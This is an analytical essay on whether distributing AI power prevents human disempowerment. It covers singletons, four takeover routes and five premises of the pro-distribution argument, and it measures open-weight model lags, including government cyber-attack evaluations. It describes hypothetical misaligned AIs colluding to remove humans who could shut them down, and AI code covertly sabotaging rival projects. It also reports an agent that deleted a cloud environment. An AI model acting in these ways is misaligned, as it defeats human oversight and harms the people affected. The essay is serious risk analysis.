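# Whether distributing AI power protects humanity from disempowerment

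## What it means to distribute AI power and to disempower humanity

Distributing AI power means developing and using artificial intelligence in a way that keeps any single AI system, company or state from getting far ahead of the rest. Many people who worry about an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power at humanity's expense, see distribution as a safeguard. They argue that if several parties have comparable AI, each can resist an attempt by any other to rule. Sceptics answer that humanity could lose control of its future to many AI systems as easily as to one. The two sides often mean different things by "distribute" and "disempower", and some of their disagreement disappears once these terms are defined.

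### One ruler or several

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Mild cases may already exist. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites an Air Canada customer-service chatbot that contradicted the airline's policy, presumably because it was optimising for seeming helpful. That explanation is a guess, and an ordinary mistake can look much the same from outside. The main worry is a system capable of long-range planning whose goals conflict with what humans want.

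In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can block any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine (one far beyond humans at nearly all mental tasks) that nobody else is strong enough to stop.

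Bostrom thinks a singleton need not be a tyranny, since it could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide what it does. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as halting a dangerous arms race. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, absorb ideas from abroad or face intervention, but Bostrom points out that none of these correctives would operate on a singleton that went wrong, because it has no neighbours. Much of the appeal of distributing power is that it keeps these correctives available.

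A large number of agents could also form a singleton, so counting AI systems is a poor measure of how far power is spread. On Bostrom's account, this could happen by convergence, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same goals. The shared goals and their holders would together count as the agency. A million separately owned AI systems with one common goal could therefore be a singleton if they were jointly strong enough. The textbook entry *What is an AI singleton?* would exclude this case because it defines a singleton more narrowly, as an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans.

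A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, traces the phrase to Bostrom, who tied it to "complete world domination". Such an advantage need not produce a singleton, because its holder might decline to use it. A singleton such as a world republic might also come about by agreement, without anyone ever having had a decisive strategic advantage.

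Historical examples of a decisive lead are contested. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes strategists who liken a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Readers had already argued over that comparison under a post by KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. One said that a few hundred Spaniards had twice conquered an empire. Others replied that disease, hostage-taking and crowds of local rebels had contributed much to the conquests, and a later commenter answered that an AI would recruit human allies too. The early American monopoly on the atomic bomb is also disputed. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, treats it as a lead too small to bring dominance, while one of Grace's commenters thought a ruthless government could have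 dominated the world with it. Whether a lead is decisive depends on what everyone else can still do, which is hard to judge even in hindsight.

An AI's lead can also be dangerous when it isn't decisive and gives the AI no prospect of ruling. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious global harm and at least ten million deaths.

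A unipolar world has one dominant AI system or controller, and a multipolar world has several of comparable strength. If one laboratory's system could disable every rival project, the world would be unipolar. Wu describes the multipolar alternative as several AI systems with different goals, each holding part of the power and none able to destroy or control the others. The present market is multipolar but concentrated in a few companies. Chin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces. Wu judges the multipolar world safer for humans. Yet in the worst multipolar scenario Wu considers, AI systems enslave people while human labour is still useful and later leave them to famine and disease, even though no single system becomes dominant.

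### What humans would lose

Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call it permanent only if humanity has lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. People could be permanently disempowered while alive and materially comfortable. Handing decisions to machines is not permanent disempowerment so long as humans can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement.

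The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*. Power over others is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to achieve one's ends is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and above all to build a flourishing life.

Bales then describes three forms that disempowerment could take. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. A basketball coach who drills a consenting team for the players' own good has power over them but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of power to get food and shelter, form relationships and lead a meaningful life. Disenfranchisement happens when humanity as a whole no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. One form can occur without another. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth and live well on it while AI systems build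 a civilisation out of the rest of the galaxy. Those humans are disenfranchised but not incapacitated, and Bales accepts that some readers would hesitate to call them disempowered.

The argument that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it holds for domination, since nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but not for the power to achieve things. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain years of life. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because money, energy and computing help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect them to seek the power to achieve things, which they can gain without others losing it.

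Getting from there to human disempowerment requires further premises. AI systems might acquire resources that humans need, or use what they have acquired to control people. According to Bales, much depends on how far-reaching the systems' goals are. A stock-trading system needs very few resources to advise on one trade within the next minute, but it could use nearly any resource if its goal were to make money with no limit on time or method. A system has a motive to control humans only while it is strong enough to overpower them and still has something to gain from their labour or lose from their resistance. Even then, trade might serve its goals better than force. Bales considers the case for the most extreme premises speculative and is sceptical of takeover, but does not dismiss it.

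Humanity could be disempowered in these ways without any single agent gaining what humans lose. Bales notes that many systems with modest goals, each using a little power over people, might together incapacitate them, and that many systems each taking a few resources could strip people of necessities, much as locusts strip a field. Disenfranchisement could build up in the same way without any system aiming at it. Bales leaves the modelling of such groups to other work, so these are possibilities, not forecasts. Several systems could also dominate a person together. If someone's employer, bank and police force each rely on a different AI system, and the person can't challenge any of these systems, then that person is dominated even though each system holds only part of the power over them.

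Humans can also lose power without an AI or anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that disruption alone can cause humans to lose it. In one of their cases, from December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a software environment in Amazon's cloud service, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon and its customers lost control of something they relied on, and nobody gained lasting control of anything. They recovered, so the case supports the argument that control can be lost this way but provides little evidence about whether such losses could become permanent for humanity.

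### What people mean by distribution

"Democratising AI" is a common slogan for distributing AI power, and it covers aims that can conflict. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between spreading AI's use, development, profits and governance. Setting profits aside, the questions are whether many people can use AI, whether many organisations can develop it, and whether many parties have authority over its use, including the authority to refuse it.

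People often have access to an AI system without authority over it. A business that rents a language model, for example, has no say in how the provider trains it or when the provider withdraws it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) describes this as leasing, with control remaining with the owner, and concludes that democratic control of large AI systems is illusory because building them takes immense effort. That conclusion is too strong for models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone leaked them within about a week, and Meta could not recall the copies. Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights controls that copy, but not the development of the next model.

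Having several AI suppliers to choose from does not give people authority over the decisions that affect them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) proposes a practical standard: whether the people affected can understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. Someone refused a loan by a bank's AI gains nothing from the existence of five rival models if the bank chooses which one to use.

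More people can gain the ability to develop AI while very few hold authority over it. Seger and colleagues recount how Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that imitates visual styles because they feared people would use it to mislead others. Eleven days later, one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, and published the result. That person's decision, made on everyone's behalf, allowed far more people to build with the technique. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company behind Stable Diffusion, defended open release by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the technology. Seger and colleagues remark that his argument supported dispersing control but did not address who should make such a consequential decision.

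The opposite arrangement combines broad authority with narrow access. An AI tool for discovering drugs directly helps fairly few researchers, and others could use it to design toxins. A public might decide, through a fair process, to license a few users and share the resulting medicines with everyone who needs them. The word "openness" needs similar care. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* lists openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and a laboratory could offer any of these while withholding the rest.

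These distinctions concern how power is spread among people and their organisations, which is separate from how it is spread among AI systems. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) models AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and the people, although it finds AI's power today most obvious in what people know and the stories they tell. If AI does become such a centre, a balance of power among AI systems would not guarantee one among humans. A dictator could run each ministry on a different developer's model, which would spread power among AIs but leave it concentrated among humans. A well-functioning democracy could have the reverse problem if every citizen, company and agency relied on copies of one model, because a misaligned goal in that model would be present in every copy.

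### Four routes to disempowerment

Amadori and colleagues observe that accounts of how humanity might lose power range from a sudden coup by one machine to a slow surrender of functions. Bales adds that some humans might use AI against the rest. Most of these scenarios follow one of four routes.

1. *Takeover by one misaligned system*: a single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to take control from humans.
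2. *Takeover by several misaligned systems*: a number of AIs, none of them dominant alone, take control from humans, whether by cooperating or while competing with one another.
3. *Gradual disempowerment*: human influence shrinks as institutions come to need people less, with no seizure of power by any AI.
4. *Seizure of power by a small group of humans using AI*: a company, government or faction uses AI systems to place itself beyond everyone else's power to resist.

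It might be hard to tell a power grab by people from a takeover by AI. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google lets a strategic-advisor AI guide its decisions. The company grows too powerful for society to stop, while code that the AI wrote and people struggle to understand quietly sabotages other AI projects. To outsiders, this would look like a power grab by Google's executives, even if the AI was effectively in charge and the executives had not noticed. Rival laboratories able to detect the sabotage might have stopped it, but more people using Google's products would have made no difference or would have helped the company gain power.

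## The argument that distribution protects, premise by premise

The case for distributing AI power is at least as old as OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. At its launch that December, OpenAI (2015) called for AI to extend individual human wills and to be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. The original text said "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The original wording appears in the press release that Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

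Under the proviso, safety limits how widely AI is distributed, but Altman also made the bolder claim that distribution makes AI safer. When the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that most humans are good and that together they contain the few who aren't. He argued that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else.

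### Replies and restatements

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted that interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) and answered it with a parable. In 1920, some worried elites want to stop any one nation from monopolising the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, and post instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both have been destroyed.

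Alexander then imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr. Good publishes the work before finishing the tests, Dr. Amoral can download the AI and switch it on. Openness therefore lets the most careless developer decide when the AI is switched on. Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he argued that it would fail in a "hard takeoff", with AI going from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human level in about a month, because many people would have useful AIs for hardly any time. Who owned an AI would also matter much less if its developers couldn't control it.

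Emails in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) show that Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk the post on 2 January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought everyone should benefit from the finished AI but OpenAI need not share the science, although sharing everything was right for the time being. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published part of this exchange to show that Musk had never understood the mission to require open release. Within about three weeks of OpenAI's launch, then, two of its founders had privately agreed that it could distribute AI's benefits without distributing the ability to build it.

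Alexander has also changed his view, and calls himself neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written the month after a July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights. He once assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them would be a frontier developer. Training takes so much computing power, however, that people who download a model today can use it but can't easily build a better one. This removes much of Dr. Amoral's advantage, though Dr. Amoral could still retrain a downloaded model to do what its developer forbade.

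Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, presents a choice between two safe futures. In the "Singleton" future, the most trustworthy people happen to build superintelligence first, and safety depends on their designing it impeccably. In the "Plural" future, nearly everyone has powerful AI, and safety comes from many capable parties checking one another. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural future but considers them worth accepting to avoid tyranny. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, takes a similar position in a personal essay, *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026). Barak thinks no party, not even a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

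OpenAI returned to the argument in 2026. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that either a handful of companies will hold power through superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that the second would be much better. Two months later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called a future of broadly distributed power "safer" and set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most of what people can). In 2015 Altman had expected AIs to police other AIs. The 2026 plan instead emphasises resilience, meaning the institutions and systems that help a society withstand and recover from disruption, much as seatbelts, licences and traffic laws made cars tolerable. Broad access is supposed to let more of the world help build these institutions and systems.

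Neither document relies on distribution alone. Altman adds that OpenAI must make its systems safe and that it may someday have to give up some empowerment for more resilience. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development. In September 2026 Altman named loss of control over alignment and concentration of power as the two scenarios that could derail AI progress (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

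The two worries call for different arrangements. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October that Altman had told staff about three proposals for developing advanced AI safely. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), they were an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman preferred the agency and rejected the single dominant company, but said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge in the meantime. An agency able to halt every frontier project would itself concentrate a great deal of power, so Altman's preferred future distributes power less fully than Naam's.

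### The five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out in full. To reach the conclusion that distributing AI power protects humanity from disempowerment, it needs five premises:

1. Followers stay close to the leader, so that no AI or controller gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The followers can stop an attack in time.
3. Not all of the AIs are misaligned.
4. The misaligned ones do not combine against humans.
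5. The resulting balance preserves human power, and not only a balance among AIs.

The first two premises concern capability. A rival two years behind may be too weak to check the leader, and even a rival level with the leader is little use if an attack succeeds before anyone can respond. Several supporters of distribution concede that the first premise won't hold by itself. Barak accepts that more computing power, data and energy produce more intelligence, and worries that concentration could be the default. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a public research commons with access to frontier-scale computing, but admits that even a well-funded one would not match the largest laboratories' budgets.

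The third and fourth premises concern the AIs' goals, and if one is false, the other can partly compensate. If some AIs are aligned, they may be able to defeat a coalition of the others. If none is aligned, humans might still be safe for a while because the AIs are occupied with blocking one another. Konwinski indirectly supports the third premise by arguing that safety comes from correcting errors, so more independent researchers at the frontier should find more errors. That would make misalignment rarer if the researchers find the flaws before someone exploits them.

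Alexander's two objections from 2015 apply to these premises. A hard takeoff would break the first premise or leave too little time for the second, and an unsolved control problem threatens the third. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, raises a different problem for the third in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He notes that humans vary enormously, while AI developers use broadly the same training and alignment techniques, which may fail in a correlated way. The AIs may even derive from very few base models. Altman's comparison with a mostly good humanity assumes a kind of variety that AIs might not have.

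The fifth premise gets the least attention in these statements, perhaps because it is easy to assume that AIs that check one another do so on behalf of people.

### What preventing a singleton would achieve

If only a singleton could disempower humanity, preventing one would be enough to keep humanity safe. If humanity could be disempowered without a singleton, preventing one would close some routes to disempowerment and leave others open. Humanity could also be safe under some singletons, such as a democratic world republic.

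A singleton can consist of many agents, so ten evenly matched AIs that jointly overthrew humans and then enforced a lasting settlement among themselves might count as a singleton, although none had ever led the others. Even if one insists on this basis that every successful takeover ends in a singleton, keeping the AIs evenly matched would not have prevented this one. Distribution prevents one AI or controller from pulling far ahead, so the argument that it protects humanity depends on whether disempowerment requires such a lead.

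A little probability makes the stakes clearer. Let U be the event that one AI or controller gains a decisive strategic advantage, and D the event that humanity is disempowered. Then

P(D) = P(U) × P(D | U) + P(not U) × P(D | not U).

Distribution is meant to lower P(U). In the most optimistic version of the argument, P(D | not U) is zero. Suppose instead, using invented numbers, that U has a 50% chance, and that disempowerment follows in 40% of worlds with U and 20% of worlds without it. The total risk is then 30%. Cutting the chance of U to 10% lowers the total to 22%, but 18 of those 22 points now come from worlds in which nobody pulled ahead.

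The gain also depends on how the distribution comes about. If the measures that keep AIs similarly powerful also rush developers or give more people access to dangerous models, they could raise P(D | not U). In this example, an increase from 20% to 29% would cancel the benefit. Alexander objected to openness on these grounds in 2015, arguing that it would protect against monopoly but make an uncontrolled AI more likely.

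### Four test cases

The second premise is that rivals can stop an attack in time. Altman described roughly this case to Levy, in which nine aligned AIs face one misaligned AI, all with different owners and equal resources. The nine would win a simple contest of strength, but Amodei argues that even a small fraction of misaligned AIs could exploit technologies that favour attack over defence. A pathogen, for example, spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and organise large numbers of people to take it. Amodei is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where investment might let defence keep up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued for developing defensive technologies faster, which would make the second premise more likely to hold.

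Even if the nine aligned AIs fail to stop the attack, they may still prevent permanent disempowerment. A misaligned AI could kill a great many people without being able to rule the survivors, and the nine could help those survivors recover. Distribution would achieve nothing if the attack killed everyone. The nine also need permission to act. If their owners spend a week deciding whether to intervene against another company's system, equal capability may not help.

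If all ten AIs are instead misaligned, but still equal in strength and with different aims, the third premise fails and the case tests the fourth. No AI can dominate the other nine, but humans no longer help maintain the balance of power unless they have something to offer. The AIs might fight each other with no regard for the people harmed. They might agree to remove humans and divide what remains, because each has a reason to get rid of anyone who could switch it off. Or some of them might seek humans as allies, since even a weak party can decide a contest between equals. Humans would do best as allies, but their safety would depend on the AIs continuing to need them.

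A market with many products could still be close to this case. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, described to Luisa Rodriguez a world in which one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs. He thinks this amounts to about ten minds deciding almost everything. Giving every person a personal AGI would not change that number much if the AGIs were all copies of a few models.

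The fifth premise is hardest to defend when no AI is misaligned and nobody attacks anyone. Suppose that ten firms own ten equally capable AIs, each of which does exactly what its owner wants, and that the firms no longer need workers or voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they rely on human labour and thought. As that reliance shrinks, so does people's ability to keep these institutions working for them. Workers can't usefully strike if nobody needs their labour, and a government has less reason to listen to its citizens if it can do without their work.

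At first the ten owners would still be in charge, so this would be rule by a few people. But an owner who kept overruling an AI with better judgement would fall behind the other nine, so each would have a reason to interfere less. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), power could concentrate in small groups or pass from humans entirely as AI agents built on a few models take over decisions that millions of people used to make. Sienicki and Sienicki note that each transfer of a decision could be reasonable while their combined effect weakened the institutions through which people challenge decisions. People could then still hold formal authority after losing any real influence.

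Barak disputes the idea that market forces will drive people to cede control, arguing that an economy is ultimately about what humans value and that people and legislators can choose to keep their autonomy. This is a fair point against treating the outcome as inevitable, but it applies only while people have something that firms and governments must respect, such as money to spend or binding votes. Altman says governments may need new economic models so that everyone shares in the value AI creates, which suggests that handing out AI tools won't guarantee everyone a share. Amodei describes a political version of the same failure, in which several powers with comparable AI can't overcome one another, but this balance doesn't stop each from repressing its own population.

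The remaining case has one dominant AI, fully aligned with a small group that controls it. The first premise fails here, so the case tests how much depends on that premise. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that an aligned AGI pursues human goals by definition, so if it can dominate humanity, its controllers can too. The paper describes it as plausible that no human could be trusted with so much power. The case for distribution is strongest here, because better alignment would only make the AI serve the group more reliably, while comparable AIs in other hands could stop it.

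However, *Misalignment or misuse?* adds that if several people have access to such an AGI, any of them could try to subjugate the rest, so protection still depends on whether the others can respond in time. A dominant group also might not disempower humanity, since it might be answerable to a public able to replace it. People who favour a single joint project are counting on something like this. In 2015 Alexander was fairly relaxed about the scenario. He preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but didn't think rule by Google was comparable to human extinction. That ranking is defensible, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

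### History and the burden of proof

Naam argues that advocates of concentration have to prove their case, because plural societies have lasted and have done the most for their people's freedom and well-being, whereas over-concentrated power caused some of the last century's worst catastrophes. Naam thinks the fear of runaway AI, by comparison, rests on thought experiments with unproven assumptions, so without "extremely strong evidence (not just hypotheticals)", people should favour the plural world. Altman and Pachocki appeal to history more briefly, saying that concentrated power has created fragility and shared power has made societies more resilient.

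But the rivals in this history were all human, and all needed other humans. Kings needed soldiers and factory owners needed workers, and the soldiers and workers could refuse. Amodei observes that autocracies are still limited because they need people to carry out orders, and people often balk at inhumane ones. He adds that an autocracy run with AI would not have this limit. If this dependence did much to make plural societies humane, their success is weak evidence about a world where the powerful no longer need other people.

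The reply weakens the fifth premise, but it also strengthens the case against letting a small group control a dominant AI. Past tyrants had to keep enough people cooperating, and a ruler with obedient AI would not. Alexander's example of restraint, that the United States mostly failed to press its early nuclear monopoly, offers little comfort. Wu reports Bostrom's argument that whatever dissuades a human organisation from turning a decisive strategic advantage into a singleton would be less effective at restraining an AI. Wu doubts that a single AI will come to dominate, but that doubt doesn't address whether an AI with such an advantage would hold back.

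Naam's placement of the burden of proof works best for technologies whose failures people can survive and learn from, such as his precedents of the printing press, the internet and mobile phones. A commenter under the essay suggested a less favorable comparison, a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". If the first serious failure of advanced AI could be permanent, the strong evidence Naam asks for might come too late to use. An entrenched dictatorship run with AI could also be permanent, so proof of that danger might also come too late.

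## How far followers trail the leading AI systems

The argument for distributing AI power depends on followers staying close enough to the leader to deny it a decisive strategic advantage. Researchers can check this by measuring the capability lag, the time between a leading system reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models, and the best Chinese ones, three to eight months behind the public frontier. Whether that is close enough depends on how fast the leader is improving and how much computing capacity each side has.

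### Measuring a lag

Researchers measure a follower's lag by finding when a leader's model first scored at least as high on the same index and counting the time in between. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

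The measured lag depends on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. A release-day figure therefore makes followers look closer than an average over several months does. Raschka's release-day figures for earlier open-weight models include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

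Researchers must also decide what counts as catching up. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), or about 7 index points, since January 2023. It counted a follower as caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, at 125 points, counted as having caught GPT-4, at 126. Under the same rule, Llama 3.1 405B had no lag for a while in 2024, although it was 71 days behind under Raschka's stricter rule.

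Epoch AI changed its procedure for May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and accepted a match if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag averaged four months and the gap averaged 8 points. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

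The longer figure fits better with how fast the index rises. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind, because the procedure changed between the two studies and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval.

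### Five lags for one model

The choice of tests can matter even more. There are at least five different estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI also noted that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked level with systems only two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reports in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The other two estimates come from hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

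| Basis for the comparison | Closed models of similar strength | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's benchmark results, as read by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate, reported by CFR | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Long simulated attack, AISI | weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
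| Nine benchmarks in five fields, CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

CAISI's method comes from scoring school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It gives equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and a different weighting would produce a different estimate of the lag.

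CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them are not public, which seems to explain much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro narrowly beat the older Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other languages. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Lags measured on private tests are therefore a better guide to what a follower could do in situations it wasn't prepared for.

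A model's score also depends on how much effort testers put into getting good results from it. A model may do better with more attempts, more room to reason in text, or software tailored to it. AISI did no special tuning of this kind for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Someone determined to get the most out of a downloaded model might therefore trail the frontier by a little less than the published lag.

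### Hacking skills

Researchers have studied hacking more closely than other dangerous skills. AISI gives each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks range from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that require over ten years' experience. AISI also runs "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

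In July 2026 the best open-weight model AISI had tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On the short tasks it matched closed models released four months earlier, and in the network attack it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare. It has less confidence in the seven-month figure because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall in a network because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it lacks a particular hacking skill.

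The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two closed models had done so in six and seven. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American average as 76.2%. The American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

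UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. The results therefore compare Kimi K3 with the American models as Anthropic and OpenAI could use them, without the restrictions their customers face.

Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier on general benchmarks than in hacking. In May Dario Amodei had put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model rivalling the best American ones on key benchmarks. The release didn't disprove Amodei's estimate, which was about hacking, where the joint test found Kimi K3 well behind. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which would have passed on general skills but not hacking skills, because Claude's filters block advanced hacking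 requests. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of such copying, but the test results alone can't prove it.

GLM-5.2 shows the reverse pattern. CAISI (2026) found that it was about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier. There is no fixed rule for estimating the lag in one field from the lag in another.

Later results fall in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skills in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, so long lags are not limited to hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models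 performed comparably on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four months to the model's release and five to the release of its weights.

AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has "broadly held" while the skills available to anyone have increased. In July, AISI did not know whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By the end of the year, one open-weight model had reached a similar level.

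### Companies and countries

The leading closed laboratories are closer to one another than to open-weight models. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The gap of about four points between first and last equals roughly three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year, and it is smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

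Lags measured by date are slightly shorter. Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April, eight weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro had achieved a higher score, and Muse Spark reached a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed about two months earlier. The lead also changed hands quickly, with Google taking it on 19 February and losing it to OpenAI on 5 March. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic was in front by November, with a record 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2. These changes in the lead support the first premise about as well as public scores can, though they involve only a few companies, all of them American.

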